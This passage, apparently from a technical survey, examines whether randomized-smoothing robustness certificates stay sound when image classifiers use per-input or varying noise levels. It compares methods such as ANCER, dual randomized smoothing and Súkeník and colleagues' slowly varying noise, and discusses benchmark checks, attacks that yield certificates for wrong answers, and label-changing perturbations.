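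All of the ANCER results rely on the memory, so the objections about order, resets and arbitrary radii apply to them as well. The memory is also harder to run with ellipsoids. The program can easily check whether an input lies inside a stored ellipsoid by putting the differences into the formula above, but checking whether two ellipsoids overlap is harder because the distance between their centres isn't enough to tell. Suppose two ellipses each extend 1 horizontally and 0.25 vertically from their centres. They overlap if one centre is 0.7 to the right of the other, but not if it is 0.7 above.

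For ellipsoids lined up with the pixel axes, let *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* be how far the two extend along axis *i*, and let *dᵢ* be the difference between their centres along that axis. They are separate exactly when some number λ between 0 and 1 satisfies

Σ *dᵢ*² / (*aᵢ*²/λ + *bᵢ*²/(1 − λ)) > 1.

For two balls, the best choice of λ reduces this to comparing the distance between their centers with the sum of their radii. For ellipsoids, the program has to search for λ separately for each pair. If the ellipsoids overlap, it must also find how far to shrink the new one. Eiras and colleagues acknowledge that these steps add to the running time.

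RANCER, a later method by some of the same researchers, also allows ellipsoids that are tilted relative to the pixel axes. The sum in the overlap test no longer splits into one term per pixel value, so the test needs calculations with whole matrices. A freely tilted ellipsoid in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 takes about 4.7 million numbers to describe, compared with 3,072 for the axis lengths of an aligned one. A memory of such regions would be far larger unless the method restricted their shape.

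### Storing noise levels instead of answers

Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2021) use a different kind of memory in *Pretrain-to-Finetune Adversarial Training via Sample-wise Randomized Smoothing*. They divide the input space into "robust regions" and use one noise level throughout each region. Sun and colleagues describe these regions as ℓ2 balls that the system creates and stores as inputs arrive. Every certified region must fit inside a single robust region.

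Suppose the first input creates a robust region of radius 1.0 with σ = 0.5, and its certified radius is 0.6. A second input then arrives 0.7 away. It must also use σ = 0.5, even if another level would suit it better, and its certified radius can't exceed 0.3, the distance to the edge of the robust region. The vote can still give it a different class from the first input. If it does, the usual proof for a single noise level shows that the two certified regions can't overlap, so the second radius is at most 0.1.

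In this method, the radius therefore still depends on the network's votes through the smoothing formula, so assigning a constant radius of 4 would not be valid. However, robust regions with different noise levels must not overlap, even when their inputs have the same class. An input 0.05 outside an existing robust region can have a certified radius of at most 0.05, unless its own robust region uses the same noise level. Alfarra and colleagues' memory has no such limit for inputs of the same class.

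According to Súkeník and colleagues, Wang and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and it outperformed earlier methods mainly on CIFAR-10. Súkeník and colleagues accept the mathematics but think the method requires quite a lot of computation. They also object that the first input in an area fixes the noise level for those that follow, so the classifier still depends on the order of inputs. An altered image that arrives first can therefore create a robust region with a noise level that the original image would not have received.

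Sun and colleagues add that storing regions during use prevents the system from processing inputs in parallel. The restriction is tighter here than in Alfarra and colleagues' method because the system must know which robust region an input belongs to before it can add noise.

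## Can the noise level vary without a memory?

The noise level can vary without a memory if a fixed rule chooses it for every input and the certificate allows for the level the rule would choose for an altered version of that input. The system's answer then doesn't depend on earlier inputs, so restarting the system or running separate copies does no harm. Súkeník and colleagues use a rule that lets the noise level change everywhere, but only very slowly. Sun and colleagues let it jump between a few values and end each certified region before the boundary where the level changes.

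### Comparing votes at two noise levels

Suppose the system adds noise of level σ₀ to an image *x*₀ and noise of level σ₁ to an altered version *x*₁. The certificate is based only on class A's share of the votes at *x*₀, *p*A. To cover *x*₁, it must hold for every base classifier that gives A that share, including the one least favourable to A at *x*₁. That classifier returns another class, B, wherever noisy copies of *x*₁ are most common relative to noisy copies of *x*₀.

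If the two noise levels are equal, those places lie beyond a flat boundary, which leads to the usual radius. Súkeník and colleagues prove that if the levels differ, the boundary is a sphere. When σ₁ is smaller than σ₀, the noisy copies of *x*₁ lie closer together, and B fills a ball centred at

*x*₀ + (σ₀² / (σ₀² − σ₁²)) (*x*₁ − *x*₀).

When σ₁ is larger than σ₀, B is everything outside a ball. With σ₀ = 0.5 and σ₁ = 0.475, the sphere's centre is about ten times as far from *x*₀ as *x*₁ is. As the two noise levels approach each other, the centre moves farther away and the sphere flattens into the usual boundary.

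The share of noisy copies that land in a ball has no simple formula, but a program can compute it from the non-central chi-squared distribution. The certificate can cover *x*₁ if B's share there is below one half even in this worst case.

### Why image size limits the variation

In high dimensions, a small change in the noise level can reverse the vote on the same image. Noise at level σ in *N* dimensions has a length of about σ√*N*, which varies by only about 0.7σ, however large *N* is. For a CIFAR-10 image, noise at σ = 0.5 has a length of about 27.7, give or take 0.35. At σ = 0.47 the length is about 26.0, give or take 0.33, so the two ranges hardly overlap.

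Suppose the base classifier returns B within a distance of 26.6 of the image and A everywhere else. At σ = 0.5, A gets about 99.9% of the votes, and the usual formula would give a radius of about 1.55. At σ = 0.47, B gets about 95% of the votes at the same image. If the input were a single number, the effect would be negligible, because an interval around it that held 0.1% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.5 would hold about 0.106% at σ = 0.47.

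Súkeník and colleagues calculate how far the noise level can fall before certification becomes impossible. If σ₁/σ₀ is below the value in the table, the votes at *x*₀ can't certify *x*₁, however close the two images are.

| A's share of the votes at *x*₀ | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.946 | 0.973 | 0.997 |
| 99% | 0.924 | 0.961 | 0.995 |
| 99.9% | 0.908 | 0.953 | 0.994 |
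| 99.993% | 0.892 | 0.945 | 0.993 |

At a share of 99.9%, the noise level can therefore fall by at most 9.2% on MNIST, 4.7% on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% on ImageNet. A similar limit applies when the noise level is higher at *x*₁ than at *x*₀. The last row is about the highest share that 100,000 votes can establish, so a more confident classifier would allow little more variation in the noise level.

Staying above these ratios is necessary but not sufficient, because the minimum ratio rises with the distance between the images. For a CIFAR-10 image with σ₀ = 0.5 and a share of 99.9%, an altered version at a distance of 1 needs a ratio of at least about 0.97.

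Larger images are also farther apart, so the noise level can change more between them. But reaching proportionally larger radii takes more noise, which tightens the limit again. Súkeník and colleagues estimate that the permitted relative difference in noise between two random test images still shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. They find the same problem when they adapt a different proof of smoothing certificates, based on a measure of how much two distributions differ. Estimating the runner-up's share separately doesn't remove the problem either.

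### Noise that changes slowly

Súkeník and colleagues measure how fast a rule σ(*x*) changes by its semi-elasticity. The rule has semi-elasticity *r* if, for every pair of inputs,

|log σ(*x*₀) − log σ(*x*₁)| ≤ *r* ‖*x*₀ − *x*₁‖.

An input at distance *a* from *x*₀ then has a noise level between σ₀e^(−*ra*) and σ₀e^(*ra*). With *r* = 0.01, the level can change by about 1% over a distance of 1.

The certificate doesn't require the exact noise level at every altered image, which is hard to work out. Súkeník and colleagues prove that if the certificate holds at some distance for the lowest and highest possible noise levels, it also holds for all the levels between them. The certified radius is therefore the largest *R* for which B's worst-case share at distance *R* stays below one half with noise of both σ₀e^(−*rR*) and σ₀e^(*rR*).

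For σ₀ = 0.5 and a vote share of 99.9%, a single noise level gives a radius of 1.55. For an image the size of those in CIFAR-10, varying the noise reduces this to about 1.44 at *r* = 0.01 and 1.21 at *r* = 0.02. For an ImageNet photograph, the radius falls to about 0.47 and 0.24 at the same values of *r*. Súkeník and colleagues prove that varying the noise never gives a larger radius than a single noise level with the same σ₀ and vote share. Varying the noise therefore helps only if the benefit of giving each image a more suitable σ₀ outweighs this loss.

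These certificates all describe the same classifier, because σ(*x*) is a fixed function and the calculation accounts for its value at every altered image. Valid regions of different classes therefore can't overlap.

The rule they tested is

σ(*x*) = σ*b* · exp(*r*(*d*(*x*) − *m*)),

where σ*b* is a base noise level, *d*(*x*) is the average distance from *x* to its 20 nearest training images, and *m* is a constant (5 for CIFAR-10 and 1.5 for MNIST). The idea is that an image far from all the training images is probably also far from the decision boundary, so it can take more noise. Moving *x* by some distance changes *d*(*x*) by at most that distance, so the rule has semi-elasticity *r*. With *r* = 0.01, a CIFAR-10 image with *d*(*x*) = 10 gets only 5% more noise than the base level. The searches for the largest radius could give one image several times as much noise as another.

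Súkeník and colleagues tested the method with base levels of 0.12, 0.25 and 0.5, and with *r* = 0.01 and 0.02. It certified more images than a single noise level at base levels of 0.12 and 0.25, but generally did worse at 0.5. At a base level of 0.12, sampling keeps the radii below about 0.5, so with *r* = 0.01 the noise can change by at most about 0.5% inside a region. Higher base levels allow larger regions, so the noise can change more within them and the loss is greater.

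The clearest gain was near the largest radius that sampling allows. Certified accuracy drops abruptly to zero there with a single noise level, but falls more gradually with varying levels. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed. On CIFAR-10 with *r* = 0.01, it was 85.2%, 78.0% and 67.3% at the three base levels with varying noise, compared with 85.1%, 79.2% and 67.4% with a single level, and none of these differences was statistically significant over eight runs. The gaps in accuracy between classes, such as cats and ships, didn't narrow.

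Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 15 to 20 seconds, up from about 15. The method couldn't run on ImageNet because the chi-squared calculation becomes numerically unstable in so many dimensions.

Súkeník and colleagues also tested artificial data designed to suit their rule. In two dimensions, with *r* = 0.2, accuracy rose from 94.3% to 96.0%. In 400 dimensions, with *r* = 0.005, it stayed at 62.3%. They suspect that the rule suits photographs less well because the distance between two images is a poor measure of how different their contents are. They hope for better rules, though these would still have to satisfy the limits in the table.

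### Noise that is constant inside each region

Sun and colleagues avoid this cost by keeping the noise level constant throughout each certified region. Their Theorem 4.1 considers an input *x*₀ and a rule σ(*x*) that has the same value everywhere within a distance *R*σ of *x*₀. Let *R*c be the usual radius at that noise level, σ(*x*₀)Φ⁻¹(*p*A). The theorem states that the system gives the same answer at *x*₀ and at every input closer to it than

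min(*R*σ, *R*c).

Within *R*σ, the system uses σ(*x*₀) for every input, so it gives the same answers as a smoothed classifier with that single noise level. The usual certificate for that classifier holds up to *R*c. The rule's behavior outside the region doesn't affect the certificate.

The theorem removes the earlier conflict on the line, where the base classifier returns B between −0.5 and 0.5 and A elsewhere. Suppose σ = 0.1 for inputs less than 1 from the origin and σ = 2 for all others. The point 2 has a usual radius of 2.34, but the noise level changes at a distance of 1 from it, so its certified region runs only from 1 to 3. The point 0 keeps its radius of 0.49, so the two regions no longer overlap.

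Inputs close to a jump lose most of their certified radius. The point 1.1 would have a radius of about 1.9 at σ = 2, but it is 0.1 from the jump, so its certified radius is 0.1.

### Certifying the choice of noise

It is easy to see where the noise level jumps in this example, but not when a neural network chooses it. Someone then has to prove that the network would make the same choice for every nearby image. This is itself a robustness problem, with noise levels in place of classes, and Sun and colleagues solve it with a second use of randomized smoothing. They call the method "dual randomized smoothing". (Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, use the same name for a different method, which addresses the way certified radii shrink as images get larger.)

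The system first makes many noisy copies of the image at a fixed noise level, usually 1.0. For each copy, a network called the variance estimator votes for one noise level from a short list (0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 for CIFAR-10). The system selects the level with the most votes and calculates *R*σ from its share of the votes, using the usual formula. It then makes new copies at that level, and the classifier's votes on them give the predicted class and *R*c. The certified radius is the smaller of *R*σ and *R*c.

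For example, suppose the level 0.5 wins with 93% of the estimator's votes, and "cat" then wins with 98% of the classifier's votes. Ignoring sampling error, *R*σ is 1.0 × Φ⁻¹(0.93), or about 1.48, and *R*c is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.98), or about 1.03. The certified radius is 1.03. If the level 0.5 had won with only 75%, *R*σ would be about 0.67, and so would the certified radius.

When an altered image arrives, the system repeats both votes on it. Unlike the classifier in Hong and colleagues' theorem, the system doesn't need the clean image, because *R*σ guarantees that the estimator will choose the same noise level.

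Both votes rely on sampling, so either radius can be too large. By Theorem 4.2, if *R*c is wrong with probability at most α and *R*σ is wrong with probability at most β, the combined certificate is wrong with probability at most α + β. Sun and colleagues keep the total at 0.001 by allowing each vote 0.0005. This reduces *R*c only slightly, from 2.2900 to 2.2877 with σ = 1.0 and a 99% share of 100,000 votes.

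### Training the estimator

To make training labels for the estimator, Sun and colleagues certify each training image at every noise level on the list, using only 100 noisy copies, and compare the radii. They don't simply label the image with the best level, because some mistakes matter much more than others. An image with radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 at the three levels loses everything if the estimator chooses wrongly, but one with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 loses little. Each level *i* therefore gets a target probability that depends on its radius *Rᵢ*,

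exp(*Rᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*Rⱼ*).

This gives the best level about 71% for the image with radii of 0, 1.6 and 0, and about 36% for the other image.

The training objective also rewards the estimator for choosing the same level for different noisy copies of an image. This makes the estimator choose the best level less often, but it increases *R*σ, so being near a jump reduces the radius for fewer images.

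The classifier can then train further on images with the noise levels the estimator chooses. The whole process took about 19.5 hours on one graphics card for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, making the labels alone took 42.2 hours on 128 cards.

### Why the regions cannot conflict

The certificates describe one fixed system, so if they are valid, the general proof already rules out conflicts. The construction also allows a direct proof. The estimator assigns every image to exactly one cell, and each cell has its own noise level. Suppose two images have different predicted classes.

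If the images have different noise levels, each certified region lies entirely inside its own cell, because its radius is at most *R*σ. The regions can't overlap, even if the images have the same predicted class, because a point in both would need two noise levels and the estimator assigns each point only one.

If the images have the same noise level, the same smoothed classifier produced both predictions. Each certified radius is at most the usual radius *R*c for that classifier, and the usual radii of two differently classified images add up to no more than the distance between them. The certified regions therefore can't overlap either. This holds even if the cell consists of several separate pieces and the two images are in different ones, because the smoothed classifier for that noise level is defined for every image.

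Sampling error can still cause a conflict, as it can with a single noise level.

### Why the dimension limit does not apply

In dual randomized smoothing, the noise level can double or quadruple from one cell to the next, although Súkeník and colleagues' limit for CIFAR-10 is a few per cent. These are compatible because the limit applies to a certificate at *x*₀ that covers an image with a different noise level, and no certified region in the dual method contains such an image.

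Sun and colleagues attribute their greater freedom to a different type of proof, based on how quickly the class scores can change, but the constant noise level inside each region matters more. Súkeník and colleagues note that their worst case becomes the usual flat boundary when the two noise levels are equal, even if the level varies elsewhere, so Cohen and colleagues' original proof would also establish Theorem 4.1. With 100,000 votes per CIFAR-10 image, no proof could certify a region from the vote shares alone if the noise level fell by 10% inside it, because some base classifier with those shares would make the certificate false.

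### What the extra freedom gains

Sun and colleagues compared their method with single noise levels and with Multiscale, an earlier method by Jeong and Shin that tries several noise levels and uses the largest one that can certify the input. All the methods first remove some of the noise from each noisy copy of the input with a diffusion model, a network trained to restore noisy images. Each certificate used 10,000 noisy copies per vote. The tables give certified accuracy in per cent at five ℓ2 radii. "Tuned" means that part of the system had further training for its varying noise levels.

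| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single level, σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single level, σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0 |
| Single level, σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 4.9 |
| Dual | 68.3 | 41.3 | 19.9 | 7.6 | 3.5 |
| Multiscale, tuned | 76.5 | 39.2 | 21.3 | 11.4 | 5.3 |
| Dual, tuned | 70.5 | 45.3 | 24.7 | 12.5 | 6.7 |

| ImageNet | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
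|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single level, σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Single level, σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Dual | 67.8 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 15.6 |
| Multiscale, tuned | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual, tuned | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Sun and colleagues highlight relative gains in certified accuracy over Multiscale. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 15.6% higher at a radius of 0.5 (a rise from 39.2% to 45.3% of the images), 20.0% higher at 0.75 and 15.7% higher at 1.0. On ImageNet, it was 8.6% higher at 0.5, 17.1% higher at 1.0 and 9.1% higher at 1.5. Multiscale had higher ordinary accuracy on both datasets and higher certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0 on ImageNet.

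The dual system's benefit is smaller when compared with single noise levels. At every radius in the ImageNet table, one of the two single levels beats the tuned dual system. On CIFAR-10, a single level of σ = 0.5 beats it at every radius up to 1.0, and the dual system leads only at 1.5 and 2.0. The single-level classifiers were not tuned, so these comparisons, if anything, favour the dual system.

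The advantage of the dual system is that it covers the whole range. On CIFAR-10, a single noise level of σ = 0.5 certifies nothing at a radius of 2.0, and σ = 1.0 has an ordinary accuracy of only 48%. The tuned dual system certifies 6.7% at that radius and has an ordinary accuracy of 70.5%. It would suit a user who needs both ordinary accuracy and some certification at large radii, but a user who cares about one particular radius would do better with the best single noise level for it.

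If the estimator always chose the noise level with the largest correct certificate, and *R*σ never reduced the radius, the dual system would match or beat any fixed noise level at every radius. But at a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the untuned system certifies only 41.3% of the images, while σ = 0.25 alone certifies 57.0%. The difference comes from poor choices of noise level and from images too close to a jump.

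Adding more noise levels can lower certified accuracy. When Sun and colleagues added 0.75 to the list of levels, the untuned system's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell from 41.3% to 35.0%. They suggest that choosing among four levels and certifying the choice is harder for the estimator. With only 0.25 and 0.5 on the list, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose to 48.4% and ordinary accuracy to 78.4%, but the system certified nothing at a radius of 1.75 or more.

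The dual method took 22.58 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 image, about 60% longer than the 14.07 seconds for a single noise level. Multiscale averaged 20.21 seconds, but it needs about 42 seconds for an image it must certify at all three levels. The dual method takes the same time for every image, and it can process images in parallel because no result depends on an earlier one.

### Later work in 2026

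*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) shapes the noise for each input to match the directions in which realistic images vary, which it estimates from nearby data. The paper cites Súkeník and colleagues' finding that varying the noise between inputs can make certificates unsound unless the noise varies slowly. In response, it keeps the estimated shape "fixed at x for certification".

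As with Hong and colleagues' method, the certificate covers an altered image only if the system still uses the noise shape from *x*, or if someone proves that the shape estimated from the altered image is the same or close enough. The paper proves that its estimate converges to the true local shape of the data, but that shape can differ between *x* and the altered image.

Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that, even with a constant noise level, the usual radius can be too large when a system discards some noisy copies, for example those on which the classifier has low confidence, and computes the vote shares from the rest. The fraction it keeps can change as the image changes, and the usual formula does not account for this. Their simplest remedy is to divide each class's votes by the total number of copies, including the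 discarded ones, which makes the radius valid without changing any prediction.

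## Do conflicts occur on image benchmarks?

Conflicts seem very rare among ordinary test images. In the most direct published check, Alfarra and colleagues chose a noise level for each CIFAR-10 and ImageNet image and never found two overlapping certified regions with different predicted classes. But test images lie so far apart that even badly wrong certificates would usually pass this check.

### The direct check

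The memory in Alfarra and colleagues' system compares each new region with all the stored ones, so running it over a test set compares every pair of images once. They ran it with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They trained the CIFAR-10 networks in three ways: on noisy images, on adversarial examples against the smoothed classifier, and with MACER, which rewards large radii. On ImageNet they used only the first two.

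The search for each image's noise level started at 0.12, 0.25 or 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and at 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 on ImageNet. Each certificate used 100,000 noisy copies of the image and a failure probability of 0.001. Some networks also used a separate noise level for each image during training. Counting these networks separately gives 18 combinations of training and starting noise on CIFAR-10 and 12 on ImageNet.

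They also ran the check with ℓ1 certificates, which use uniform noise that adds a random amount between −λ and λ to each number and have radius λ(*p*A − *p*B). The memory detected no overlapping regions in these runs, apparently not even within the same class.

The paper doesn't state how many images it compared, but it probably used the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images and 500 ImageNet images. Its certified accuracies for MACER on CIFAR-10 include 3.97% and 1.39%, whereas scores on 1,000 images would be multiples of 0.1%. Its ImageNet scores for ℓ2 are all multiples of 0.2%, which fits 500 images. Eiras and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this earlier paper, certified the same numbers of images, and their table repeats the earlier paper's ℓ1 scores.

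A set of 500 images has 124,750 pairs, and a set of 10,000 has 49,995,000. If the CIFAR-10 predictions were spread evenly over the ten classes, about 45 million of those pairs would have different predicted classes. Repeating the check for 18 combinations adds less evidence than 18 independent checks would, because the distances between the images are the same every time.

Alfarra and colleagues' printed code compares the ℓ2 distance between two images with the sum of their radii, which is the right test for ℓ2 balls. If the ℓ1 runs used the same line, the test was stricter than necessary, because the ℓ1 distance between two images is never smaller than the ℓ2 distance. The printed code can't be exactly what they ran, though, because it would stop with an error at the second image, when it searches a list for that image in a way that PyTorch doesn't allow.

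The paper also doesn't report the smallest gap between two regions of different classes, which would have shown how much larger the radii could grow before conflicts appeared.

### Are the images far enough apart?

Alfarra and colleagues suggest three reasons for the result. Images have so many dimensions that they lie far apart compared with certified radii. When two images are close, the classifier tends to predict the same class for both. Noise levels must stay moderate to preserve accuracy, which keeps the radii small, at about 4σ or less.

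Two regions can overlap only if the distance between their centres is at most the sum of their radii, so large distances and small radii are parts of the same explanation. If two images of *N* numbers each are an ℓ2 distance *D* apart, the root-mean-square difference between corresponding numbers is *D*/√*N*. The table converts this difference into steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

| Radius of both regions | Distance at which they meet | Typical difference, CIFAR-10 | Typical difference, ImageNet |
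|---|---|---|---|
| 0.784 | 1.57 | 7 steps | 1 step |
| 2.6 | 5.2 | 24 steps | 3 steps |
| 3.8 | 7.6 | 35 steps | 4 steps |

The first radius is the average that Alfarra and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 networks that were trained on noisy images and used per-input noise only for certification. The second is the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify at σ = 0.68, which is roughly where a search of 900 rounds would end if σ started at 0.5 and rose at its usual pace. This limit fits their CIFAR-10 results, in which at most 0.7% of the images had a correct prediction and a radius of 2.5 or more. The third is the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify at σ = 1.

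On ImageNet, distance alone is almost a complete explanation. Two regions at the ceiling would meet only if their photographs typically differed by about 4 steps out of 255, so the photographs would have to be nearly identical apart from small details. The ceiling was slightly higher than the table suggests. Alfarra and colleagues write that the chosen noise levels were at most 1.0, but they certify 2% of the ImageNet images at a radius of 4.0, which takes a noise level of at least 1.05 with 100,000 samples. A search of 400 rounds from σ = 1 could reach a noise level of about 1.08 and a radius of 4.1, which would raise the typical difference to only about 5 steps.

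An overlap is more plausible on CIFAR-10. If pictures of a small bird and a small aeroplane against the same grey sky differ by 100 steps in 5% of their pixels and match everywhere else, they are about 4.9 apart, so regions of radius 2.6 around them would overlap. The check found no such pair with large enough radii, but the number of dimensions doesn't rule one out.

The average radius of 0.784 is a poor measure of this risk because it counts every misclassified image as having a radius of zero, although these images have certified regions that can conflict with others. Certified accuracy also excludes their radii, so the published scores don't show how large the largest regions are.

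The average of 0.784 also doesn't seem to describe a single network. A network's average radius on this definition equals the area under its curve of certified accuracy against radius. The same table gives the best certified accuracy of any network at each radius, so no single network's area can exceed about 0.72. The 0.784 may instead be the average of each image's best radius across several networks.

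The ℓ1 result was much easier to obtain. If two CIFAR-10 images differ by 0.1 in every color channel of every pixel, they are 5.5 apart in ℓ2 but 307 apart in ℓ1. Only 2% of the CIFAR-10 images had a correct prediction and an ℓ1 radius of 2.0 or more, so the regions around almost any two distinct photographs would be too far apart to overlap.

The remaining explanation, that close images get the same prediction, matters only for pairs close enough for their certified regions to overlap. Alfarra and colleagues write that they found this in the rare cases where images were close, but they give no count. The explanation also concerns only natural images. It fails for adversarial examples, which certificates are meant to guard against, because these are by definition close to an image that gets a different prediction.

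### Published measurements of class separation

Other researchers have measured the distances between images of different classes, but their results don't settle the ℓ2 case. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports the smallest ℓ∞ distances, found by an exact search. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between images with different labels is 0.212 for two training images and 0.220 for a test image and a training image.

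These distances are large for ℓ∞ certificates. The paper compares them with 0.031, the usual limit on changes to CIFAR-10 images. Two ℓ∞ balls of that radius meet only if their centres are within 0.062 of each other, so balls around differently labelled training images can't overlap. The paper uses this separation to argue that a classifier could be both accurate and robust on these images, but the separation doesn't show that any particular certificate is true.

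An ℓ∞ distance only loosely constrains the ℓ2 distance. Two CIFAR-10 images that are 0.220 apart in ℓ∞ could be anywhere from 0.22 to 12.2 apart in ℓ2, depending on how many of their 3,072 values differ by that much. Two regions with the average radius of 0.784 meet when their centers are 1.57 apart in ℓ2, which is inside that range. The ℓ∞ measurement therefore neither confirms nor contradicts Alfarra and colleagues' explanation.

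*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) measures the separation between classes in ℓ2, on the grounds that ℓ∞ distances between images are not representative. For each image, it averages the distances to the nearest 10% of images from other classes, then averages the smallest 10% of these averages. This suits the paper's purpose of comparing versions of a dataset, but it can hide a single unusually close pair, and a conflict requires only one.

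Súkeník and colleagues estimate that a radius of 4 or 5 would cause no overlaps among the CIFAR-10 test images, which implies that differently classified images are at least 8 to 10 apart. If so, even regions at the σ = 1 ceiling couldn't overlap. But the bird and aeroplane show how a pair could be closer, so confirming the estimate requires an exact search.

That search should also group images by predicted class, because comparing only images with different true labels would leave out two close photographs of cats that the classifier labels differently. Comparing all 50 million pairs of 10,000 images takes little compute by current standards.

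### Intersections between larger regions

The follow-up method ANCER, which gives each number in an image its own noise level, certifies larger regions on the same test sets. On CIFAR-10 networks trained on noisy images, its average proxy radius, a measure based on volume, was 1.77, compared with 1.12 when using one noise level per image. Eiras and colleagues report a low number of intersections, whereas the earlier work reported none.

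They don't give the number or say whether the intersecting regions had different predicted classes. If any did, their certificates conflicted as first computed, before the memory adjusted them. But some of the intersections may have been false alarms, because for ℓ1-type regions the program tests a larger ellipsoid drawn around each region instead of the region itself.

Eiras and colleagues report that no input fell inside a stored region of a different class. Any conflicts between test images would therefore have been crossings, where the two regions overlap but neither contains the other's centre.

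### What an attacker could find

A certificate covers every point in its region, but the benchmark check uses only the test images, which were not chosen to break certificates. A ball of radius 0.784 around a typical CIFAR-10 image contains about 10^3,600 images, counting only those with whole-number pixel values. In the published check, the system usually classified only one of these, the image at the centre.

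In the earlier example on the line, a test set that included the point 2 but no points near 0 would show no conflict, although an attacker could change the classifier's answer by moving the input from 2 to 0.

Alfarra and colleagues conclude from their check that the memory never altered a result, and they use the names of the systems with and without it interchangeably. This does not affect the published scores, but the two systems can respond differently to an attack because only the one with a memory enforces its stored regions.

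A more informative test would search inside each region. For an image *x* with class A and radius *R*, it would look for an input *z* less than *R* away that the system assigns to another class. It would have to choose the noise level again for each candidate *z*, as the deployed system would, and then take the vote at that level. Keeping the level chosen for *x* would only test the ordinary certificate for a single noise level, which is already known to hold apart from sampling and rounding errors.

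Any counterexample must receive a different noise level from *x*, because A still wins throughout the region at the original level. The tester could start with inputs that fool the network at a lower noise level and push the search for σ towards that level, or look for inputs where the search moves to a higher level and a different class wins.

The test would be practical on CIFAR-10. Choosing the noise and using the memory added about 0.2 seconds per image in the experiments, and a vote with 100 noisy copies takes a few milliseconds. Trying 1,000 candidates would take a little over three minutes per image, or about 28 hours for 500 images on one graphics card. The tester would confirm each apparent success with 100,000 new noisy copies.

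The search for σ is random, so the same image can get a slightly different noise level on each run. The tester would need to fix the random seed or report how often an attack works over repeated runs. A system with a single noise level would serve as a control, since any successful attacks on it should come only from sampling or rounding errors.

One confirmed successful attack would prove that a published type of certificate is false for a real photograph and a trained network. A failed search would be weaker evidence, since a better attack might succeed. It could not replace the proof that Súkeník and colleagues require, which must cover every altered image, each at its own noise level.

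Nobody appears to have published such a search. Hong and colleagues (2025) still call per-input noise a "potential soundness pitfall", and their argument rests on the conditions of the smoothing theorem, not on an attack. It is therefore unknown how often per-input noise produces false certificates on real images.

### Certificates for wrong answers

An attacker can obtain a certificate for a wrong answer even if every certificate is true and no regions conflict. In *Breaking Certified Defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) altered images so that the classifier assigned them the wrong class with a large certified radius. The changes were large in the certificate's norm, but smooth and faint enough that a person would hardly notice them.

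A faint change to an image can still be large in ℓ2 distance. Adding 0.05 to each number in a CIFAR-10 image changes each one by only about 13 steps out of 255, but moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 2.77. Suppose the original is certified as "cat" with radius 1.0 and the brighter version as "dog" with radius 1.5. The radii add up to 2.5, which is less than 2.77, so the regions don't overlap and both certificates can be true.

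*Certified but Fooled!* (2025) examines whether smaller changes can achieve this. It reports attacks on ImageNet classifiers that are hard to see and still produce large certificates for the wrong class, which it calls "ghost certificates". The distance rule applies here too, so if both certificates are true of the same classifier and the wrong class has the larger radius, the change must be more than twice the original image's certified radius.

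Comparing regions can't expose this attack, because true certificates never conflict. A user who receives only the altered image also has no region around the original to compare with the altered image's region. A large radius therefore doesn't show that an input is genuine, and a system that accepts every input with a large enough radius would accept the altered image.

### When people would change the label

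A certified region can also contain images that people would put in a different class. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes to MNIST digits that led human labellers to read a different digit, while the classifier provably kept its original answer. The certificate correctly guarantees that the classifier's answer won't change in these cases, so the classifier is certain to mislabel the altered image.

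Suppose the certified region around a handwritten 3 includes an image in which faint extra strokes turn the 3 into an 8. If the certificate is correct, the classifier labels that image a 3. Any certified region around the altered image then has the same predicted class as the original region, so the overlap counts as harmless. Only a comparison with human labels would reveal that the classifier mislabels the altered image.

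The risk of conflict is clearest at large ℓ∞ radii. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.4 lets every pixel change by up to 102 of 255 steps, which can fade existing strokes and add new ones. At a radius of 0.5, the region around every image contains the same uniform grey image, because no pixel value is more than 0.5 from the middle of the scale. Two certificates with this radius and different classes would therefore always conflict, however different the images look.

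In the extreme case, identical images have different labels. *OCCAM* (2024) found no such images in CIFAR-10, 3 among 20,000 images in CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), and 8 among 40,000 in ImageNet. A deterministic classifier gives both copies the same answer, so their certified regions don't conflict, but the answer is wrong according to at least one of the two labels.

Larger certified radii are therefore not always better. If people's labels change within a short distance of an input, a correct classifier has to change its answer there too. A certificate that extends past that point is either false or guarantees a wrong answer.

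## Can certified classifiers be combined without creating conflicts?

Yes, but the certificate must cover the choice of classifier as well as the chosen classifier's answer. A cascade, the best-known combination, doesn't certify that choice, so its certificates can be false even if every member's certificates are true.

### How a cascade works

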